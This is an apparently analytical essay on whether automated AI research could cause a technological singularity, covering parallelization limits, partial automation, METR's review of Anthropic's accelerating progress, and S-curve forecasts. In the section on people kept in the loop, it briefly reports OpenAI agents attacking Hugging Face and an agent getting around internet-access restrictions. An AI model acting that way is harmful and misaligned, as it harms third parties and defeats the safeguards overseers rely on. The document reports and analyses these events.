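Even with unlimited chips, a million researchers cannot always finish a project a million times as fast as one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Adding any number of today's engineers would not double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and each round builds on the one before.

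Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a project consists of ten week-long experiments, each designed from the results of the one before, it takes at least ten weeks. More chips let a laboratory run more such projects at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each project.

Large numbers of researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, because making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. AIs doing research can share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects them to be much easier to coordinate than people. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

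Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion. The explosion would go ahead if methods of dividing up the work improved as quickly as the number of AI researchers grew. If they improved more slowly, it could be delayed, or progress could settle at a higher but steady growth rate. Nobody has measured how quickly the methods improve. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents stop helping.

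### When machines do 99 per cent

Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that AI could transform the world this century. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he wrote that the weakest point in his argument was the possibility that AI would automate only 99 per cent of what science and technology need. He conceded that the last 1 per cent could plausibly hold up everything else. For example, AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or fail to get permission from regulators.

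Karnofsky replied that extreme automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for machines to develop ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, which would supply one another with energy, materials and computing power. Fewer activities would then need to be automated, but machines would still have to do nearly everything within them, including the physical testing. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had not worked out how they would do it.

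Leaving 1 per cent of tasks to people is less of an obstacle to a singularity defined by the pace of progress. Amdahl's law then allows a 100-fold speed-up. Jones and Tonetti's stricter formula, with σ at 0.3 and nobody changing jobs, allows about a 7-fold one. Both would exceed the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI set for the pace of progress, but only Amdahl's figure would exceed the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

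The share of tasks left to people can also keep falling. If it halves each year, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, Amdahl's limit doubles each year, from 10 to 20 to 40. The limit eventually passes any finite threshold, even though machines never do everything. Aghion and colleagues describe a similar process in research, where a constant number of researchers work on fewer and fewer tasks and progress keeps growing exponentially even though σ is below 1.

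The explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe can still happen despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. It is hard to predict whether it will from the tasks machines have already taken over, because the last tasks left to people are likely to be the ones machines do worst. Jones and Tonetti constructed examples in which the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth explodes in some of these examples and stays finite in others.

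### A temporary burst

Partial automation can also cause very fast growth that later slows. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests this with a modified version of Tom Davidson's economic model, in which AI gradually takes over tasks as developers train larger systems. In the original model, AI eventually does every task, while in the modified version automation stops permanently at a chosen limit.

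| Most tasks that AI ever does | Peak growth of world output, per year | Period of growth at 10 per cent or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | from 2037 onwards |
| 95% | 71% | 2037 to 2084 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038 to 2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038 to 2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044 to 2049 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

With automation limited to 80 per cent, growth still passes Davidson's threshold of 30 per cent a year. The dates depend on assumptions from the time of GPT-4 and are less informative than the pattern, which simple arithmetic explains. If automation raises output tenfold and then stops, growth during the rise averages 26 per cent a year over ten years, but under 5 per cent a year over fifty.

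Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate slowly. In their main projection, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than without the acceleration. If people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people themselves improve. But for the first 75 years, the projection looks the same whether or not machines can eventually do those tasks.

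*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to the economists' belief in weak links. Assumptions about the speed of automation matter at least as much. When Jones and Tonetti keep the same weak links but assume that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. They estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. For private business as a whole, they find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation were twice the true rate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

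A burst of growth in output doesn't necessarily bring a burst of knowledge, but the same reasoning applies to research. Machines could take over most research work within a few years, produce results faster than people can absorb them, and then be slowed by the tasks still left to people. If a singularity is defined by the rate of progress, one would have begun and ended without full automation.

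### Limits that full automation leaves in place

Machines can remove the delays that come from human thinking, writing and checking, but not the time it takes for cells to grow or for a patient to respond to a drug. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new medicine takes twelve years to develop, with four spent on human design, analysis and paperwork and eight on animal studies and clinical trials. If machines did all the human work instantly, the medicine would still take eight years. Full automation would then give a speed-up of 1.5, which is below the lowest threshold in the table.

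But long trials delay new medicines without necessarily limiting how many arrive each year. With enough patients, clinics and money, companies could run ten times as many trials at once. After eight years, they would then get ten times as many results each year, although each trial would take as long as it does now. Slow experiments limit the pace more when each one depends on the one before.

Chips and energy are somewhere in between. Machines could eventually build more chip factories and power stations, and build them faster, but becoming a better programmer does not immediately give an AI more electricity. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI whose intelligence explodes while physical tasks remain essential. Its direct effect on the production of goods could be modest, but would be much larger if the AI also discovered how to do physical work better.

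Good ideas may also become scarce. People need more and more time to learn what earlier researchers found, though Aghion and colleagues note that an AI able to take in far more knowledge might avoid this problem. If ideas are scarce because the easy discoveries are running out, an AI would face the same shortage as people.

### People kept in the loop by choice

Some tasks may remain with people because people insist on it. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* gives the example of DoNotPay, a startup that planned to have an AI system feed instructions to a defendant contesting a traffic ticket in court. State bar associations threatened the company with criminal charges. Governments may never let machines replace judges and politicians, and sports fans want to watch people compete. Most such jobs hardly slow discovery, because research doesn't have to wait for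 them. But when an experiment or a product release needs a person's permission, work on it stops until that person grants it.

In 2026, leading AI companies began to discuss delays of this kind openly. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate on it. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

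OpenAI had already slowed down voluntarily. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, as it described in *Path to Astra*. In September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Training could have continued, but OpenAI decided that people should first improve the safeguards.

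Amdahl's law shows how much a rule of this sort could slow progress. Suppose a new generation of models used to take 20 weeks, and automated researchers could produce one in a week. If outside evaluators then need four weeks to examine it before work on the next may start, each generation takes five weeks. Progress is four times as fast as before instead of twenty, and speeding up the automated researchers further would barely change that.

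A rule requiring human review is easiest to keep while progress is slow. At the old pace, a company that waits four weeks for an evaluation loses four weeks of progress. If its machines can work twenty times as fast, it loses what would have been 80 weeks of progress at the old pace, and a competitor that skips the evaluation gets that far ahead. A company therefore has more reason to drop human review as its machines get faster, unless its competitors have to wait too.

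## What AI has done to the speed of AI research so far

Most AI research happens inside a few companies, and outsiders usually have to guess its speed from the models those companies release. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal records. METR concluded in its November 5 report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, probably mostly because its researchers were using AI.

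### What METR saw

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code changes, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

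The unreleased models matter because a company can use a model in its own research long before customers get it. The Indian Express reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models' scores rule out the possibility that ability jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. He notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that.

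METR measured ability mainly with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). So Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

Taking other evidence into account as well, METR estimates a factor of about two, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which can't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the index covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

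The earlier pace could also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year and then by 19. If 13 points a year would have been normal, the pace increased by a factor of about 1.5, not 1.9. But the index could also miss some progress. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI's mathematics scores have not begun rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades.

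### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start it, but that METR did not think these factors could explain why it lasted.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If that is right, AI contributes about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old pace, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace.

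The speed-up seems to have started in October 2025, about when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. That timing suggests AI contributed, but METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which makes the timing weaker evidence. The case that AI caused the speed-up depends more on what has kept the pace up since then, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence about that from the public report.

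METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computing power for both training and experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This finding is tentative because METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

People still direct the research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

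### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. METR's overall conclusions depended on redacted material, but METR was free to publish them and to disclose that dependence.

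Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He called the details commercially sensitive and said they could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

Readers can therefore examine the evidence that progress sped up, but not most of the evidence that AI caused it. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the question either. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's statement that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. A different team with the same access might have arrived at a different number.

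Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than METR's. In its August risk report, the company wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, so the statement was true, but METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In early November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. By the start of December, Rodriguez reports, the company had declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

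It is hard to say which way Anthropic's interests would bias its figures. A company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to make fast progress, but crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to expensive security measures.

### What staff report about their own speed

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. Infobae reports that METR considers these estimates very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as a speed-up of the whole company.

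METR had doubted such figures before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in an earlier risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR (2026) also ran its own survey of AI users that month and warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

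In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, although they believed it had made them faster. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before, but could not measure by how much. It had cut the pay for taking part from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so nobody could reliably tell how long each task had taken.

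Counting code is a way to measure researchers' output without relying on self-reports. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone have therefore more than doubled each researcher's output. In one simple version of such a calculation, research output is the geometric mean of code and all other work, so eight times the code with no increase in other work multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that code is as concise and as valuable per line as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when AI can produce it with little effort. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

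### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, approached the question from the other direction. She took the doubled pace of progress as given and asked how much faster researchers must be working to produce it. Her answer of roughly ten times depends on four assumptions:

1. AI has about doubled the pace of capabilities, while computing power for training has kept growing at its old rate.
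2. Capabilities depend on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If computing power does not speed up, algorithms have to make up the difference, so their progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
3. Researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, more of one can make up for less of the other, and experiments have had no unusual increase in computing power. As noted earlier, labour must then rise with the square of the speed-up in algorithms, here by a factor of 4 to 9.
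4. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. To hold the new pace, the gain from AI has to keep growing, and after several months it may need to be about tenfold.

The range in the second step depends on how much of the earlier progress came from computing power. To double the total rate of progress, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast if computing power supplied a third of it, and three times as fast if it supplied half.

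A tenfold speed-up in this sense is a bigger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

The squaring makes a modest initial error large by the end. The next table shows the first three steps for different speed-ups, assuming that half of the old progress came from computing power.

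| Speed-up of capabilities | Speed-up of algorithms | Increase in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore implies anything from less than a tripling of labour to a 25-fold increase. Cotra notes that her figure agrees surprisingly well with the 12-fold gain in the staff polls. This agreement is weak evidence, because her figure could be several times too high or too low and the staff answered the polls quickly on Slack.

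The third assumption may also be wrong. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but a company could still have bought more for experiments. If experiments had twice as much computing power as the old trend implied, the ninefold increase in labour would shrink to 4.5-fold. But if labour is a poor replacement for experiments, the increase must have been more than ninefold. In Forethought's production formula, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes 12 times the labour when ρ is −0.2 and 22 times when it is −0.4, and no amount of labour is enough when ρ is −1.

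The allowance for ideas becoming harder to find looks too small. If algorithms normally become 3 times as efficient each year, at the tripled pace they become 27 times as efficient. After six months at that pace, they are three times as efficient as they would have been. If the return to research is about 1, as Cunningham and colleagues calculated, each further percentage gain then takes three times as much effort. Holding the tripled pace therefore takes nine times the effort on the old trend and, by the square rule, 81 times the labour. Even after three months, it takes 27 times the labour.

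Nobody claims that Anthropic's researchers work 81 times as fast. So if the doubling is real and has lasted for months, at least one of the assumptions behind that figure must be wrong. Experiments may have had more computing power, the returns to research may be better than the historical figures suggest, or AI may have become the main cause of the acceleration only recently. Cotra herself calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. The safer conclusion is that if AI caused most of the acceleration, researchers' work must have sped up considerably more than progress in the models did.

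### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also tries to measure automation directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude does the work from start to finish under human supervision, not that it chooses the company's goals. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they might overrate what models contribute.

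By Amdahl's law, this share can explain little of the speed-up. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time at the old pace, and Claude does all of it instantly, research becomes only 1.35 times as fast. For researchers to be ten times as fast overall, AI's help must make them 7.4 times as fast at the other 74 per cent. This fits Anthropic's statement to METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

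*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, its agents put in 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human work. In June they still put in less than people did. However, an agent's day accomplishes less than a person's, because agents rarely did high-level planning and people still had to step in on over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI describes the system as an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

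Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead most of the research by mid-2027 and might be close to full automation by the end of that year. Two figures are too few to show whether the rise from 1 to 26 per cent is linear or exponential. A straight line through them reaches 100 per cent in early 2028, while an exponential would have reached it in November 2026.

### The case against an acceleration

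The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that part of the rise in test scores was a one-off jump, because Mythos came from a much bigger training run and bigger runs usually bring such jumps. Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen. Suppose again that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and has now risen by 19. If 5 of those points came from the jump, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old pace, which matches Ord's own estimate of the speed-up.

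The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But to accept this reply, sceptics would have to give up a good argument because of evidence they can't see. A reader who relies only on the public scores could reasonably settle on a figure between 1.4 and 1.9, since METR's result held up under almost every other change of method, including leaving out some of the models and benchmarks.

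Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. If it was catching up, part of the gain could have come from adopting methods that others already used, and that part would end once it caught up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to undermine the claim when he checked it against public data, but the data convinced him.

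Other sceptics doubt that speeding up parts of the work will speed up research for long. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam emphasized that the tasks AI automates are short and that research has diminishing returns. He also saw no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have pointed to the rising cost of each gain. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth, Help Net Security reports. A researcher on $500,000 a year costs about $2,000 per working day, so the heaviest users' agents may cost more than the researchers themselves.

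Short tasks can still add up to a large speed-up if they fill most of a researcher's week, so Naam's first point is weak evidence against METR's finding. Rising costs are a better reason to doubt that the pace will last. Companies can pay them as long as investors or customers supply the money, but costs cannot keep growing much faster than budgets.

The most direct test of research without people is a pair of case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two studies are a small sample, and Anthropic's staff have since been using stronger models. Still, the agents' good engineering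 and poor research judgement are what one would expect if machines had taken over most of the labour but people still had to decide what was worth doing.

The dispute is mostly about how large the acceleration is and whether it will continue. Even Ord's correction leaves progress 1.4 times as fast as before. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong.

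### What a factor of two asks of people

AI research at Anthropic has therefore probably accelerated, even though people still choose the directions, supervise the agents and decide what goes into the next model. This partial automation is enough to meet the lowest of the proposed thresholds.

A doubled pace is also well within what people can follow. During METR's 11-week investigation, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in 22 weeks at its old rate, and it finished training at least one new model. A small team was still able to examine the company and reach a view. The public has trouble following what METR found mainly because of the redactions, which would cause the same problem at any speed.

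Some people expect the pace to rise much further soon. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Shlegeris puts the chance of that at about one in three. Rodriguez describes how the time needed for two years' worth of progress could fall from a year to six months, then three months, then six weeks. Those are speed-ups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 times, so the tenfold pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would come between the last two.

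By Cotra's reasoning, each of these steps is much harder than the one before. If computing power supplied half of the old progress and keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 19 times as fast for capabilities to improve ten times as fast. By the square rule, this takes 361 times as much labour, and more if ideas become harder to find. By Amdahl's law, people could then keep less than seven minutes of every 40 hours of their old work, compared with almost four and a half hours if the pace of capabilities only doubled. A laboratory could leave people more to do only if its computing power also grew faster, which would require building chips, data centres and power stations faster.

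## Progress that levels off in an S-curve

However fast AI research becomes, it cannot keep speeding up for ever. The simplest way to describe growth with a limit is to add a ceiling K to the equation for exponential growth:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K)

This is the logistic equation. S is again the stock of knowledge, and r is its growth rate at the start, when S is tiny compared with the ceiling K and the bracket is close to 1. If r is 3 per cent a year, knowledge grows at 2.7 per cent a year when it reaches a tenth of the ceiling, 1.5 per cent at half and 0.3 per cent at nine tenths. Plotted over time, the stock of knowledge traces an S-curve. Diminishing returns alone, represented by β in the earlier equation, slow growth but never stop it.

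### What sets the ceiling

Physical limits on efficiency cap some kinds of progress, as in lighting. An old incandescent bulb gives about 15 lumens per watt of electricity, and the best LED lamps give about 200. A lamp cannot give out more energy as light than it takes in as electricity, so the efficiency of good white light cannot exceed roughly 350 lumens per watt. Even much smarter engineers or machines could not double the efficiency of today's best LEDs.

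People can still have more light by using more electricity, until energy runs short. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. At 3 per cent growth a year, energy use would reach that level in about 270 years. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, which might limit energy use to a lower level.

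Progress can also level off for lack of money. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), the blogger Scott Alexander describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine and then stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody wanted faster aircraft enough to pay for the next generation of engine.

If S measures knowledge, K could be the total number of useful ideas, and 1 − S/K would be the share that nobody has found yet. But nobody knows how large K is. Mathematics, for example, has infinitely many theorems, though perhaps only finitely many useful ones.

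### Why early data do not show the ceiling

The exponential that matches the start of an S-curve is always 1/(1 − S/K) times as high as the S-curve, where S is the S-curve's current level and K is its ceiling. The exponential is only 11 per cent higher when the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, a third higher at a quarter, and twice as high at half.

Suppose a quantity starts at about 1 and at first doubles every year.

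| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 |

The columns stay within 8 per cent of each other for the first three years, so anyone whose measurements are off by 10 per cent could not tell a ceiling of 100 from no ceiling. A ceiling of 10,000 still makes almost no difference in year 7.

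The physicist Theodore Modis, who by his own count has fitted 15,000 to 20,000 S-curves, is more optimistic. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that most people would notice a 15 per cent gap between an S-curve and its matching exponential, which appears when the S-curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling. However, a forecaster has to fit the exponential to the same data, and a slightly slower exponential can hide the gap. In Modis's own example, total US oil production, an exponential fitted about as well as an S-curve until 1951, when production had reached around 20 per cent of his estimated ceiling.

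*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) measured the error in estimates of an S-curve's ceiling by fitting about 35,000 curves to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling is within 20 per cent of the true one, with 90 per cent confidence. But a forecaster can't be sure that the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling, and the simulations assumed that growth was logistic.

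The ceiling an S-curve predicts can depend heavily on the period it is fitted to, and a forecaster who fits only one period won't see this. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population in the twentieth century and got a ceiling of 9 billion people. A fit to the past two thousand years gave 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as many, with a stated uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. Modis thinks both could be right if further S-curves follow the present one.

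The errors also tend to be underestimates. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs put the ceiling as low and as early as the data allow. He corrects for this by trying several fits and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 per cent too low ten years later.

### S-curves fitted to AI

METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models and found that the midpoint had already passed, on June 6, 2025. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, asserts in its title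 that capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve fit the data better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimize this error, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives the short early horizons as much weight as the long recent ones.

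According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the forecast failed with the next model released, which departed from the fitted curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint height. METR had estimated the best models of mid-2025 at between one and a half and two hours, so the curve could hardly rise above four hours. By May 2026, METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, about the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

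Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that has fared better so far. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training into models in 2024. The first curve reached its midpoint in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its midpoint in June 2026. The model gives nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until early July 2026, then levels off.

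*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates METR's horizons with a more flexible method and does not challenge the exponential growth. The paper gives May as the end of METR's plot, so the plot stops just before the two forecasts diverge. METR's study of Anthropic, which included models finished between July and October, found progress speeding up, which is evidence against a plateau. Ge and colleagues could answer that a new breakthrough has begun a third curve. That may be true, but a model that allows for this after the fact is hard to refute.

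Forecasters have predicted the end of other trends too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* notes that official forecasters kept expecting solar power to level off, and that the United Nations kept expecting the fall in birth rates to slow down. When we don't know what drives a trend, Alexander suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, that means another seven years, with a 22 per cent chance of ending within two.

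The rule's estimate depends heavily on the starting date. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. If the present curve began then, it is about two years old, and the rule gives it a 50 per cent chance of ending within another two.

### Modis's case against the singularity

Modis argues that every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve. This is probably right about the long run, but it doesn't show how much growth remains. To estimate that, he uses Kurzweil's "knee", the point where a trend starts to matter to society. Modis puts the knee at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling for US oil, world population and the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil says that many technologies are near their knee today. If so, they can grow by a factor of 14 at most.

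The argument is close to circular, because where the knee falls depends on a guess about the ceiling. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) assumed five more generations of chips and put their knee at 3 per cent of the ceiling. Six years later he assumed three more, which moved the knee to 12.5 per cent. The earlier article allowed for a ceiling up to 100 times the level at the knee.

Some of the specific forecasts in the 2012 chapter have since failed:

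- Modis expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 per cent of people to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years. By 2024 roughly two thirds were online. He had allowed for a second wave of growth, but only after a decade or so of slow growth.
- He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, about 26 times as many. (The H100 is a graphics processor, so the comparison is rough.)

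Modis did better against one forecast of explosive change. Kurzweil had used Modis's list of milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the Internet. If the change that each milestone brought had kept growing exponentially from one to the next, milestones would have been arriving every six days by 2022, and change would have become infinite within another year. That didn't happen. Modis's S-curve put the next milestone in 2033, a forecast that is harder to test because people disagree about what counts as a milestone. Modis admits that one of his timelines consisted of his own guesses.

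### Whether new curves arrive in time

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one levels off. Modis replies that the small curves make up a larger S-curve, which levels off too. Technologies can keep replacing one another in either case, so the outcome depends on how much each new one adds and how long it takes to arrive.

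| What each new curve adds | Wait for the next curve | Long-run growth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount as the last | Constant | Linear |
| Ten times as much | Constant | Exponential |
| Ten times as much | Twice as long each time | Slower than exponential |
| Ten times as much | Half as long each time | Hyperbolic |
| Half as much | Constant | Levels off at twice the first curve |

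Kurzweil's view requires the second or fourth row, and Modis's requires something like the last. In a related result, Ge and colleagues prove that when S-curves multiply one another and level off in turn, their product keeps growing until the last one levels off, but its percentage growth rate falls the whole time.

In practice, a new curve may come late or, as in aviation so far, not at all. Modis calculates that, for a smooth handover, the new process should be about 3 per cent complete when the old one is about 90 per cent complete. In American oil, the new curve came decades too late for this. Annual output peaked in 1970 and mostly fell until 2008, as happens when total production follows an S-curve. Then fracking opened up new deposits, and by 2018 output had passed its 1970 peak.

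Automated research could shorten the wait for the next technology, since machines might look for it while people are still using the last one. This supports Kurzweil's side better than the record of past technologies does, but it still assumes there is something left to find.

### A singularity that begins and ends

A singularity defined by how fast progress becomes can still happen if progress later levels off, though most arguments about S-curves assume it can't. Leveling off only rules out a singularity defined as infinite growth.

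A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, where S = K/2 and the slope is r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. If rK/4 is above the threshold, progress counts as a singularity around the midpoint and stops counting as one as the curve levels off. An S-curve rules out a singularity only if its ceiling, K, or its growth rate, r, is too low.

Suppose today's stock of knowledge is 1, r is 3 per cent a year, and people would lose track if new knowledge arrived ten times as fast as it does now.

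| Ceiling | Steepest slope, against today's | Years in which progress is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.8 times | none |
| 40 | 10.3 times | 111 to 133 |
| 100 | 25 times | 84 to 222 |
| 1,000 | 250 times | 77 to 383 |
| None | no limit | from 77 onwards |

A ceiling well above 40 has little effect on when the singularity begins and mostly determines when it ends. So even if progress must level off eventually, we can infer very little from that about whether people will lose track before then.

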